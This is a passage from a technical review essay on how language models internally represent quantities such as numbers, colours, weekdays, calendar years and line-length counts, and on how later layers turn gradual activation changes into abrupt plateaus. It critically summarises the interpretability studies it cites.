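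He concludes that the geometry and the ability to name a category are separate. The evidence for the geometry is secure because it comes from the activations and doesn't depend on the models' answers. The claim that some models cannot report the category is weaker, because position bias may have flattened Mistral's answers. Only Qwen switched its answer at a consistent place across all three ways of asking. Llama might well answer correctly if asked directly how many digits 12 has. The correlation between how sharply a model named the boundary and how strongly its space expanded was −0.14, but six models are too few to reliably detect even a fairly strong relationship.

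Temperature gave the reverse case, in which the categories have names but there is no detectable expansion at the boundary between them. Cacioli tested temperatures from −20 to 100 degrees Celsius, with the boundary between "cold" and "hot" at about 22, and the continuous formula fitted better in all six models. This result is useful because "21" and "23" look alike as text and differ mainly in what people would call them. It also agrees with the theory that learned categories stretch the space only where they change what the network has to predict, since few sentences about a temperature depend on whether 22 degrees counts as hot.

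The null result is stronger evidence against a large expansion than a modest one, because a boost that is too big for the data can turn a modest expansion into a loss, as in the example with a jump of 0.2. Cacioli also tried a false boundary at 43 degrees, and in four of the six models the loss was greater there than at the hot/cold boundary. The gap was widest in Qwen, with −0.063 at the false boundary and −0.009 at the hot/cold one. This might reflect a slight stretch near 22 degrees or the positions of the two boundaries in the range. A model's own boundary could also easily lie somewhere other than 22 degrees, because "hot" is vague and 22 degrees is cold for a bath but warm for a bedroom.

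To see whether order alone could produce a jump, Cacioli replaced the numbers with seventeen invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". Without any stated order, the gains at an arbitrary boundary were between −0.023 and +0.004. When the text first explained the order of the words, the gains were between +0.004 and +0.017. He reads this as a weak categorical effect. But nothing distinguished the words on either side of the boundary, so the method may produce gains of this size even when there is no category. The gains for real numbers were much larger in Gemma, Mistral and Phi, but only about twice as large in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen, so less of the gain in those two models could reflect a genuine jump.

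None of this tests discrimination, the core of categorical perception in people. Accuracy was at ceiling or at chance, so Cacioli could not evaluate his preregistered hypotheses about d-prime or about the strict test he attributes to McMurray. He argues that when researchers can see the geometry directly, expansion at a boundary is itself evidence of categorical structure. That is a reasonable claim about representations, but it does not establish better discrimination. A harder task, such as comparing "nine" with "12", might still establish it.

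He did find larger logit gaps for pairs that crossed the boundary than for pairs at the same logarithmic distance within a category. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the average gap was 8.39 across the boundary and 7.77 within a category. The difference was significant in five of the six models, all except Phi. But the models were asked which number is larger, and a number with more digits is always larger. A model could answer more confidently across the boundary simply because it compares the numbers' lengths.

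### The clearest layer and the layer that matters

Cacioli then changed activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to see which layers affected the answers. He trained a probe to separate the numbers on the two sides of the boundary and pushed activations along the probe's direction while the model compared numbers. The table shows the size of the resulting change in the logit gap, with the average effect of ten random directions for comparison.

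| Layer | Change along the category direction | Change along random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The jump in the geometry is clearest in the later layers, where the push hardly changed anything. The push had its largest effect at layer 5, where the pattern was still forming, but even that effect was moderate compared with a typical gap of about 8. It increased the gap at layer 5 and reduced it at layer 8.

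He found something similar in his study of Weber's law when he pushed along a direction for size. In Llama, the push had 4.1 times the effect of a push in a random direction at layer 5, but only 1.2 times at layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest. The difference between layers was smaller in Mistral, with 2.9 times the effect at layer 13 and 2.3 times at layer 22.

Cacioli takes this to mean that the layer with the clearest geometry is not the one that most affects the model's output. That may be right, but another possible explanation is that the number has already been copied to a different token. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J adds two numbers and found that attention copies the numbers to the last token of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. If Llama does something similar, changing a number at its own token in layer 16 would have little effect, even if later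 layers rely heavily on the copy. The sharp drop between layers 8 and 16 fits this explanation. Making the same change at the last token in the later layers would help distinguish the two explanations.

The direction is another weak point, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit 17 or 26 numbers perfectly whatever their labels. Many directions would therefore have fitted equally well, and the later layers may use a different one. Cacioli acknowledges this problem for the study of Weber's law, and adds that the later layers might extract size non-linearly.

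An experiment on calendar arithmetic suggests that the problem isn't specific to late layers or to poorly fitted probes. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", which it answered correctly 36.3% of the time. At layer 18, the model's representations of the numbers in these questions form circles. Training the model only to make the circles neater, without showing it any correct answers, raised its accuracy to 73.3%, about as much as ordinary training on the answers. But when they copied the neater circles back into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Copying the sixteen directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. So the training had also changed something outside the circles, and that change contributed more to the improvement than the geometry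 the researchers could recognise.

### Linear, logarithmic or circular?

Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes to read a number's value from a model's activations and concluded that the encoding is linear, which seems to contradict a logarithmic scale. The probes' predictions correlated well with the true values but were rarely exact.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models store each digit separately, as a position on a circle on which 9 is next to 0. Their probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B, while probes for the value as a whole succeeded less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva also shifted a digit halfway round its circle in Llama, which should turn 375 into 325, for example. This produced exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and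 a close one in about half, so the model uses these circles but probably also represents numbers in other ways.

Llama's mistakes support the digit account too. When Levy and Geva asked it which of two numbers was larger, it got 6% of pairs wrong when only the units digit differed, 3% when only the tens digit differed and 8% when only the hundreds digit differed. If the model were comparing positions on a single line, linear or logarithmic, pairs that differed in the hundreds should have been the easiest.

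A third group of accounts uses waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark model numbers as a helix, a line combined with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100:

$$h(n) = C\left[\,n,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{2},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{100}\right]^{\top}$$

The matrix $C$ places these components in activation space. To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on an addition problem with one number changed and then restored the original number's activation. This raised the logit of the original answer by 8.3. Using the helix's prediction of that activation instead raised it by 7.2, while using the prediction of a polynomial curve of similar complexity raised it by 3.1. In other tasks, such as integer division, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations, so it probably leaves something out.

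However, circles are not always usable. Fu and colleagues found the same waves in every system they examined, and even in the raw frequencies of numbers in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer trained on the same data. But a linear probe could read a number's last digit well from the transformer and only at chance from the LSTM, where other variation obscured the pattern.

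Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. AlQuabeh's group found compressed spacing along the direction of greatest variation in the activations, but not along the direction that best predicted the numbers' values. The same activations can support both results because probes are fitted to find one direction along which the spacing is as linear as possible, whereas Cacioli's distances include every direction. Cacioli's own explanation is that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so a linear probe can follow it. That works from 90 to 100 but much less well from 1 to 1,000, where the difference in what the methods measure explains the disagreement better.

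His choice of numbers also made circles hard to detect. Sixteen of the 26 numbers in the study of Weber's law are multiples of ten, which all fall at the same point on each of the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. He planned to test for periodic patterns only if the three formulas fitted badly. They didn't, so he never ran the test.

The helix can't be the whole story either. If its components are at right angles, the squared distance between two numbers is

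$$d^2 = a^2(n_1 - n_2)^2 + \sum_T 4r_T^2 \sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi(n_1 - n_2)}{T}\right)$$

where $a$ is the length of one step along the line and $r_T$ is the radius of the circle with period $T$. Only the difference between the numbers appears in this formula, so 9 and 10 are exactly as far apart as 15 and 16 or 99 and 100. A helix built on a straight line therefore predicts neither logarithmic compression nor jumps.

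A code that fits most of the findings would replace the straight line with a logarithmic one, keep the circles, and add a separate component for the number of digits. Levy and Geva also allow for several codes at once. In this combined code, the steps between neighbouring numbers would shrink as the numbers grew, and the distance from any fixed number would dip at every tenth number. The added digit would produce a jump only at 10, 100 and 1,000.

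## Colours, tones, emotions and counts as continuous curves

The code that best fits the findings on numbers combines a line with circles, which makes it a curve. Researchers have found curved codes for many other quantities, including hue, pitch, the length of a line of text and the calendar year. But a smooth curve on a plot doesn't prove that a code is continuous, because anyone can draw one through a few separate points.

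### Colour, pitch, taste and emotion

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, compared how people and language models arrange sensations. They described colours by hexadecimal codes such as #9B081A (a dark red), tones by frequency in hertz, tastes by the names of substances such as quinine, and emotions by words such as "afraid". They gave these descriptions to four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At every layer, they took the last token's activation for each stimulus and computed the cosine distance between each pair.

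Multidimensional scaling turns such a table of distances into a map, much as someone could reconstruct a map of a country from the distances between its towns. It chooses a point $y_i$ for each stimulus so as to minimise

$$\sum_{i<j}\big(d_{ij} - \|y_i - y_j\|\big)^2$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the measured distance. Singh and Chopra made the same kind of map from human data. They compared the models with people by representational similarity analysis and by Procrustes analysis, which rotates one map onto the other and measures the remaining mismatch.

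In the best layers, the colours formed a circle like the colour wheel, and the tones formed an arc from low to high without clusters. The emotions spread out by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how excited the person is), as they do in human ratings. The map of tastes had roughly the right shape, but the individual distances matched people's judgments less well.

These patterns were weak in the early layers, clearest somewhere in the middle and usually weaker again near the end. The pattern for taste peaked earliest and faded quickly. The one for colour peaked in the early-middle layers, with a brief late rebound in Qwen-3-4B, and the one for emotion persisted most into the later layers. Singh and Chopra don't explain the decline. One plausible reason is that the last token's activation is increasingly used to predict the next word, which may not depend on the exact hue.

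In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) found a similar layout of emotions using ordinary prose. They stopped a model after each sentence of a story and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. The distances between the six emotions in the model's ratings correlated at .92 with their distances in its activations. Linear probes also predicted the ratings well from activations the model computed before receiving any question about emotions.

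The arc of tones is weaker evidence of continuity than it looks. Singh and Chopra's example frequencies are exact notes of the musical scale, such as 261.63 Hz (middle C). If every tone has its own name, each category contains only one point, so no clusters could form. The arc might also come from the written numbers rather than from pitch, since models space numbers roughly logarithmically and musical scales are logarithmic in frequency. Pitch would be a more convincing explanation if tones an octave apart lay close together, as they do in the pitch spiral that Marjieh and colleagues recovered from models' answers in 2023.

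Overall similarity scores also reveal almost nothing about boundaries. Suppose people judge ten tones to be equally spaced, while a model makes the step from the fifth to the sixth twice as long as the others. The rank correlation between the two tables of distances is still 0.99. And if people's judgments have a wide gap at that point, a model that reproduces the gap gets a higher score.

### A count that decides when a line ends

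In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings, a new line starts whenever the next word would run past the limit. A language model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to count the characters in each line to predict these breaks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

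After layer 1, a linear probe for the number of characters on the current line explains 98.5% of the variance, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line. It takes six dimensions to capture 95% of the curve's variation. If the 150 counts were evenly spaced along a ray from the origin, the last vector would be 150 times as long as the first, and the rescaling of vectors between layers would erase most of the differences. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in clearly different directions.

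Gurnee's group also found ten features that are each active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65. The ranges overlap, so the features don't divide the counts into ten separate categories. At most counts two or three features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The ranges also widen as the count grows, which resembles the compression of large written numbers.

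To know how much room is left, the model must compare the count with the line width, which it can infer only from earlier lines. The newline token at the end of each line carries that line's width, on a curve of its own. An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention block, compares the two with the score

$$\text{score}(i, k) = (W_Q\, c_i) \cdot (W_K\, w_k)$$

where $c_i$ is the vector for a count of $i$, $w_k$ is the vector for a width of $k$, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's matrices. Before the head applies these matrices, even the best-matched pairs have a cosine of only about 0.25. The matrices turn the curves so that each count points in almost exactly the same direction as a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. Two straight codes could not do this. Their score would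 be proportional to $i \times k$, which has no peak where the count approaches the width.

The output of a single attention head is ambiguous. For example, one head responds in much the same way when 5 characters remain as when 17 do. Other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs is an evenly spaced curve for the number of characters remaining.

Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42, leaving 8. With the space before it, "tin" needs 4 characters and "aluminum" needs 9. Late in the model, the room left and the length of the likely next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, like the two axes of a graph, with "tin" at (8, 4) and "aluminum" at (8, 9). Every word that doesn't fit lies above the diagonal, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary had an AUC of 0.91,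 meaning that given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, it ranks them correctly 91% of the time.

The count also affects the model's behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average for a different count, the model's line-break prediction changed.

This is a clear case of a continuous code that leads to a discrete choice. The boundary depends on comparing the space left with the length of the next word, since eight characters are enough for some words and too few for others. If learned categories stretch space only where the next token changes, no particular count should show a stretch across texts of many widths. The count is also never written out, so it doesn't gain a digit at 10 or 100. Gurnee's group reports no break at either point, though they weren't looking for one. This fits the suggestion that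 the jumps for written numbers come from their digits.

### Seven days on a circle

Days of the week and months repeat, so a circle suits them better than a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched automatically for groups of related directions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and found circles for days and months in both models. They treat each circle as a single two-dimensional feature because a point's position on one axis restricts its position on the other, however they rotate the axes.

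Models use these circles to calculate. For prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Engels's group shifted the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of that activation with an average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this affected the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted smooth curves through the average activations for days, months, letters and ages at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation along the curve from one day to another, the model's answer passed through the days in between, whereas moving it in a straight line often made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours. For ages, distances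 along the activation curve correlated at .999 with distances along a matching curve for the model's outputs, while straight-line distances in the activations correlated at only .36.

Engels and colleagues note that the days of the week, though arranged in a circle, cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them, so the points between Monday and Tuesday may not represent anything. But they also found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

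Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested that interpretation in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found little support for it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the time of day moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. The model mostly represents the hour in a direction almost perpendicular to the circle. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move along the early–late direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

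Uncertainty between two days doesn't produce activations in the gap between them either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the days. Gupta's group then collected almost 50,000 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. The activations for each day were widely scattered. But when the group tried all seven days in turn at the end of each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the activations fell into seven separate clusters.

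They also moved activations around the circle at a steady speed in layer 2. The model's later activations and its output changed little near each day and quickly in between. The same movement at layer 28 gave a smoother change, so the smooth steering that Wurgaft's group saw could reflect how close they were to the output. (Part of the stepped pattern comes from the scores for the weekday words themselves, but some of it remains without them.)

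The circle is therefore better described as seven ordered points than as a continuum. This is weak evidence about hue or warmth, though, because days of the week are already categories and text rarely refers to anything between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues leave colour, which does have intermediate values, to future work.

### Calendar years and inferred averages

Years form a longer and finer series. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They tested whether the models judge years by their distance from a reference year $R$, using the formula

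$$d(i, j) = \big|\log|R - i| \mp \log|R - j|\big|$$

with a minus sign if both years are on the same side of $R$ and a plus sign if they are on opposite sides. With $R$ at 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is 0.69, but between 1815 and 1825 it is only 0.05. In most of the models, this formula predicted the ratings better than an ordinary logarithmic scale or the number of digits that differ.

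Li's group fixed the reference year at 2025 because fitting it freely gave results they couldn't interpret. A separate estimate, based on where neighbouring years seemed least alike, gave 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. The scale therefore seems to be finest near the present in these models, but the group chose 2025 as the centre rather than measuring it.

The present also separates two named categories, the past and the future, and distances that expand around that boundary would look much like distances that compress away from 2025. The formula puts 1925 at a distance of 9.2 from 2125 but only 1.1 from 1725, although both pairs are 200 years apart. It also fails close to the boundary, giving 2024 and 2026 a distance of zero. Comparing the formula with a version that adds a fixed amount for crossing the present would help to separate the two explanations.

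A model can also encode a quantity that the text never states. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution's mean and spread. Its activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along one smooth curve, and those for different spreads lay along another curve at right angles to it.

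Because the curve bends, a probe that separates a mean of 300 from one of 350 gets worse on means further from those values. The bend also causes side effects when steering in a straight line. Halfway from 300 to 700, the model's predictions centred on 500 but were spread much too widely. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to the original. These means don't correspond to separate words, as weekdays do, so they are better evidence than weekdays that a curve can represent a graded quantity.

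### Do category names leave a mark?

Chemical elements have both an order and named groups. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) studied the first 50 elements in Llama models. They predicted each element's activation from its position on a spiral that turns with the columns of the periodic table, then inserted the prediction into layer 20 of Llama-3.1-70B. With two versions of the spiral, 70% and 72% of the model's answers were within 2 of the correct atomic number, compared with 38% for a straight line. But the spiral also reached 48% with prompts about plain numbers, so its advantage may not come entirely from chemistry.

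Singh and Chopra cite Lei and Cooper's work as showing that deeper layers sharpen categorical distinctions. Lei and Cooper measured how the directions for different attributes, such as atomic number and group, overlap in the middle layers and separate later. Separation between attributes is different from separation between categories, such as metals moving away from non-metals. When the prompt asked for the atomic number, the clusters by group and period became less coherent in the final layers.

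Gokan and Shapiro (2026), in *Alignment and Refinement*, come closer to a proper test, though with networks that process images. They tested 21 networks, some trained only on images and others on images and language, using pairs of plain patches that differed only in hue. At every layer, they measured how well the network's activations separated the two patches in each pair, for hues around the whole colour circle. Both kinds of network already had categories centred on cyan, magenta and yellow in their first layer, which Gokan and Shapiro attribute to the colours in the training images. Language strengthened weak categories but added no new ones. Some of that difference could have other causes if the two kinds of network don't also match in design and training images.

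The language-model studies rarely measured what a test for boundary expansion needs, which is small, comparable steps on both sides of a named boundary.

| Study | Values compared | Could it have detected boundary expansion? |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and Chopra | Separate colours, tones, tastes and emotions | Not with overall scores; the distances between similar colours might show it |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Six emotions, averaged over extreme passages | No, because the averages leave out the middle of each scale |
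| Gurnee and colleagues | Every count from 1 to 150 | Yes, but no named category begins at any count |
| Engels and colleagues | Days and months | No, because each value is its own category |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Days, months, letters and ages | Only for ages, at a boundary such as 18 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Days and the points between them | It could detect separate states, but not a stretch in a graded quantity |
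| Li and colleagues | Every year from 1525 to 2524 | Only between past and future, and not with this formula |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Means 50 apart | Only a large stretch, with no named boundary to test |
| Lei and Cooper | 50 elements | Not with their analysis, which didn't compare distances across categories |
| Gokan and Shapiro | Pairs of hues around the whole circle | Yes |

The smoothness of these curves is therefore not evidence that names have no effect. The hot/cold test for temperature did examine a named boundary and found no expansion there, but it could have missed a modest one.

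Colour would make a good test for language models too. A researcher could take hues in small, perceptually equal steps from green to blue, ask the model to name each one, and check whether neighbouring activations are furthest apart where the name changes. Hexadecimal codes would need a control because, as with ordinary numbers, equally small steps can change different numbers of characters, such as one from 7E to 7F but two from 7F to 80. Shifting the brightness of the whole series slightly would move these spelling changes to different hues but should barely move the boundary between "green" and "blue".

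## How later layers turn gradual changes into abrupt ones

A model can encode a quantity along a smooth curve and still produce output that changes abruptly, because later layers transform an early activation before the model picks a word. Researchers study what those layers do by changing an early activation in small steps and measuring how much the output changes at each step.

### Mixing two prompts

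The experiment usually starts with two prompts that differ only in their last token. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They recorded the last token's activation after the first layer in each prompt. Call these activations $A$ and $B$. Then they ran the first prompt again, but replaced $A$ with the mixture

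$$A + a(B - A)$$

for 50 values of $a$ from 0 to 1. Each time, they measured how far the output was from the original:

$$d(a) = \|F(A + a(B - A)) - F(A)\|$$

Here $F$ stands for all the layers after the first. Dividing $d(a)$ by $d(1)$ gives a relative distance that starts at 0 and ends at 1. If the later layers were linear, this distance would equal $a$.

When the graph is S-shaped instead, it looks like an identification curve, with the relative distance in place of the share of "p" answers. The softmax can bend a curve made from a model's answers, but it can't have caused the bend here, because Janiak's group measured the output as an activation, before the softmax.

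The step size, which is the distance between the outputs for neighbouring values of $a$, serves as a discrimination curve. It is small where the S-curve is flat and peaks where the S-curve jumps. In the speech experiments, labelling and discrimination are separate tasks, so researchers can test how well one predicts the other. Here both curves come from the same outputs, so a jump in the S-curve guarantees a peak in the discrimination curve. The step sizes still add some information, because an output can change while staying equally far from the original. A flat stretch in $d(a)$ shows that the output has stopped changing only if the steps there are also small.

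### Flat stretches with a jump between them

For the two sentences about the house, the relative distance in Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, stayed nearly flat, jumped, and then stayed nearly flat again. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that activation space contains stable regions, within which the output barely changes, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions. Other researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus.

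The group then tested Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The jumps were steeper in larger models. Extra layers can't fully explain this, since Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28. The jumps also grew steeper during training, and in networks with random weights, the change was almost linear. Janiak's group saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

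The curves of untrained networks hardly bend, which rules out the geometry of mixing vectors as the explanation for the bend in trained ones. A straight mixture of two vectors is shorter in the middle, so its direction changes fastest there. If the two vectors are equally long and at right angles, the direction turns twice as fast at the midpoint as at either end. Since models rescale their activations, this alone could bend the curve, but the same geometry applies to untrained networks.

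The regions may follow what comes next in the text more than what the text is about. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions follow differences in meaning, but their own examples fit this narrower reading better. One of their three dissimilar pairs ends in "to call her" and "to call him", while one of their similar pairs ends in "flipped through pages of" and "flipped through pages in". "Her" and "him" are surely at least as close in meaning as "of" and "in", but the model's top prediction is "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him".

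The straight lines for similar prompts are also weaker evidence than they appear, because relative distance ends at 1 for every pair, however close the two outputs are. If "mist" and "dust" belong to one category, their outputs should be unusually close compared with the distance between their early activations, and only the absolute distances could show this.

### A little sharpening in every layer

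Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, credit this finding to an October 2025 study by Shinkle and Heimersheim of GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. Each layer made the flat stretches a little flatter and the jump a little steeper. When the researchers kept the number of intervening layers fixed, early layers sharpened the curve more than late ones. This agrees with a smaller test by Janiak and colleagues, who mixed activations after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of layer 1 and got a smoother curve that still had a clear jump.

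No layer has to do much. Suppose that $t$ is a mixture's position between the two endpoints, and that each layer moves it slightly towards the nearer one by the rule $t \to 3t^2 - 2t^3$:

| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One layer barely bends the line, but after five layers almost the whole change happens between 0.4 and 0.6. A layer that stretched the middle by only 10% would stretch it about 25-fold if the model applied it 34 times.

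Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one kind of block at a time to find out which part of a layer produces the plateaus. They first fixed every attention block's output at its average over all the mixtures, so that only the MLP blocks could respond to a change in $a$. The plateaus hardly changed. When they froze the MLP outputs instead, the plateaus disappeared. Finlayson and colleagues also attribute the effect mainly to the MLPs.

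However, the two prompts in this experiment differed only in their last token, so the information available to attention from earlier tokens was the same whatever the value of $a$. The result shows that MLPs can produce plateaus largely by themselves, but attention might matter more if two whole passages differed.

An MLP can do this to a perfectly linear code. Let $s = w \cdot h$ be a linear reading of some concept, and let $\text{ReLU}(x)$ be $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Then two units together can compute

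$$m(s) = \text{ReLU}(s - 0.4) - \text{ReLU}(s - 0.6)$$

This stays at 0 until $s$ reaches 0.4, rises to 0.2 by the time $s$ reaches 0.6, and stays there. In the earlier layer, the concept is still a direction, and its intensity varies evenly along it. Plateaus in later layers are therefore not evidence against the linear representation hypothesis for the earlier layer.

Real plateaus involve far more than two units. When Janiak's group moved from one prompt to a dissimilar one, the output jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer's MLP changed sign.

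A plateau also doesn't necessarily erase the graded information, which stays in the residual stream unless some block cancels it. Finlayson and colleagues note that activation vectors tend to grow longer from layer to layer. The graded differences can therefore become small compared with what later layers have added, though a sensitive probe might still detect them.

### Plateaus as error correction

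In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel looked for plateaus because a theory predicted them. According to the theory, models store more concepts than they have dimensions (superposition), so the concepts' directions overlap, which adds noise to every reading.

Noise from overlaps between concepts adds up. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016. If 100 concepts are active at strength 1, their overlaps typically shift the reading of an inactive concept by about 0.16. If every layer passed on such errors and added its own, the noise could swamp the computation. A layer that suppressed small readings and passed on large ones would prevent this.

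Heimersheim tested the prediction in GPT-2 Small by rotating activations in random directions while keeping their length constant. With activations from real text, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Random vectors drawn from a bell-shaped distribution showed no such plateau.

A reader of Heimersheim's report replied that this doesn't require superposition. Real inputs vary in many small ways that shouldn't affect the next word, so any model that predicts well has to be insensitive to them. Heimersheim conceded that superposition might not be needed, but argued that something in the model still has to correct the errors. The reader seems right that the experiment can't establish superposition. The two explanations are compatible, since the reader's explains why training would favour plateaus and error correction explains how the model produces them.

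Heimersheim also reported that the output changed sooner when he moved an activation towards another real activation than when he moved it in a random direction. He later lost confidence in this result because *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) introduced better-matched random directions, and he came to think that much of the difference was due to the original choice of random directions.

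If plateaus exist to suppress noise, later layers would also suppress faint traces of a concept, since a true reading of 0.16 is indistinguishable from the noise in the example. We would then expect a categorical boundary between "absent" and "present". We would have no reason to expect one between "warm" and "hot", because both readings are well above the noise.

### Are concept directions special?

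A model that corrects errors in this way should respond more to a change along one concept's direction than to an equally large change spread over several concepts' directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim test this by finding where the plateau ends. They take an activation from layer 2, rotate it towards a given direction without changing its length, and measure how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moves. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest movement that the less responsive direction produces.

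They find the angle for one direction, for another at right angles to it, and for mixtures of the two. Let $x$ and $y$ be the pushes along the two directions, each as a fraction of the push that would break the plateau on its own. They then look for the exponent $p$ that best fits the formula

$$x^p + y^p = 1$$

With $p = 2$, this is the equation of a circle. By Pythagoras' theorem, $x^2 + y^2$ is the squared length of the combined push, which is the same for any choice of perpendicular axes. The model then responds only to the size of the push, and the two original directions are not special. As $p$ increases, the circle bulges towards a square, and a mixture of the two directions needs a larger push than either direction alone. In the extreme case, each direction has its own threshold, and pushes along the other direction don't count towards it.

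A response with $p = 2$ is incompatible with superposition even if the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, such a response has at most 4,096 perpendicular directions with sensitivities of their own, and these determine its response to every other direction. Superposition requires the model to favour many more directions than that.

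Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim computed a direction for each of 33 candidate concepts, including wealth, honesty, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Each direction was the average difference between activations on matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", which a language model wrote and people checked. The researchers kept the 318 pairs of directions that overlapped least.

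| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Median $p$ |
|---|---|
| Concepts, from matched prompts | 2.30 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.16 |
| Average differences between randomly paired texts | 2.02 |
| Random directions | 2.02 |
| Main directions of variation in the activations | 1.97 |

(A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.) The fourth row is the best control, because the researchers built those directions the same way as the concept directions, except that the paired texts had no concept in common. Concept directions also had exponents above 2 in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families, and when the researchers changed the layer, threshold or distance measure. As they rotated concept directions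 towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily to 2.

The difference is consistent but small. If a model is equally sensitive to two directions, an even mixture must be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as a push along one of them to have the same effect. At $p = 2.3$ this factor is 1.05, so a push spread over two concepts is only about 5% less effective. With fully separate thresholds, the mixture would need to be 41% larger than the single push.

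The true preference may be stronger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested a small artificial network whose features they knew exactly, and found exponents between 3 and 3.4. When they used directions that only roughly matched the true features (a cosine of 0.8), the exponents fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. Directions from averaged prompts are probably rough matches too. The artificial network is evidence that misalignment lowers $p$, but it has only two layers and an unusual activation function, so we can't use it to estimate how large $p$ would be for a language model's real features.

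They offer two alternatives to error correction. Training might have made the model robust by giving its activations broad basins to settle into. Or the later layers might push any unusual activation back towards the curved surface that real text occupies, without a fixed direction for each concept. They argue that in either case, the higher exponents would show that the model treats these directions differently. They also made a preliminary attempt to discover concepts by searching for directions with the highest $p$, but the directions they found didn't otherwise behave like concepts, so a high exponent is not enough to identify a concept.

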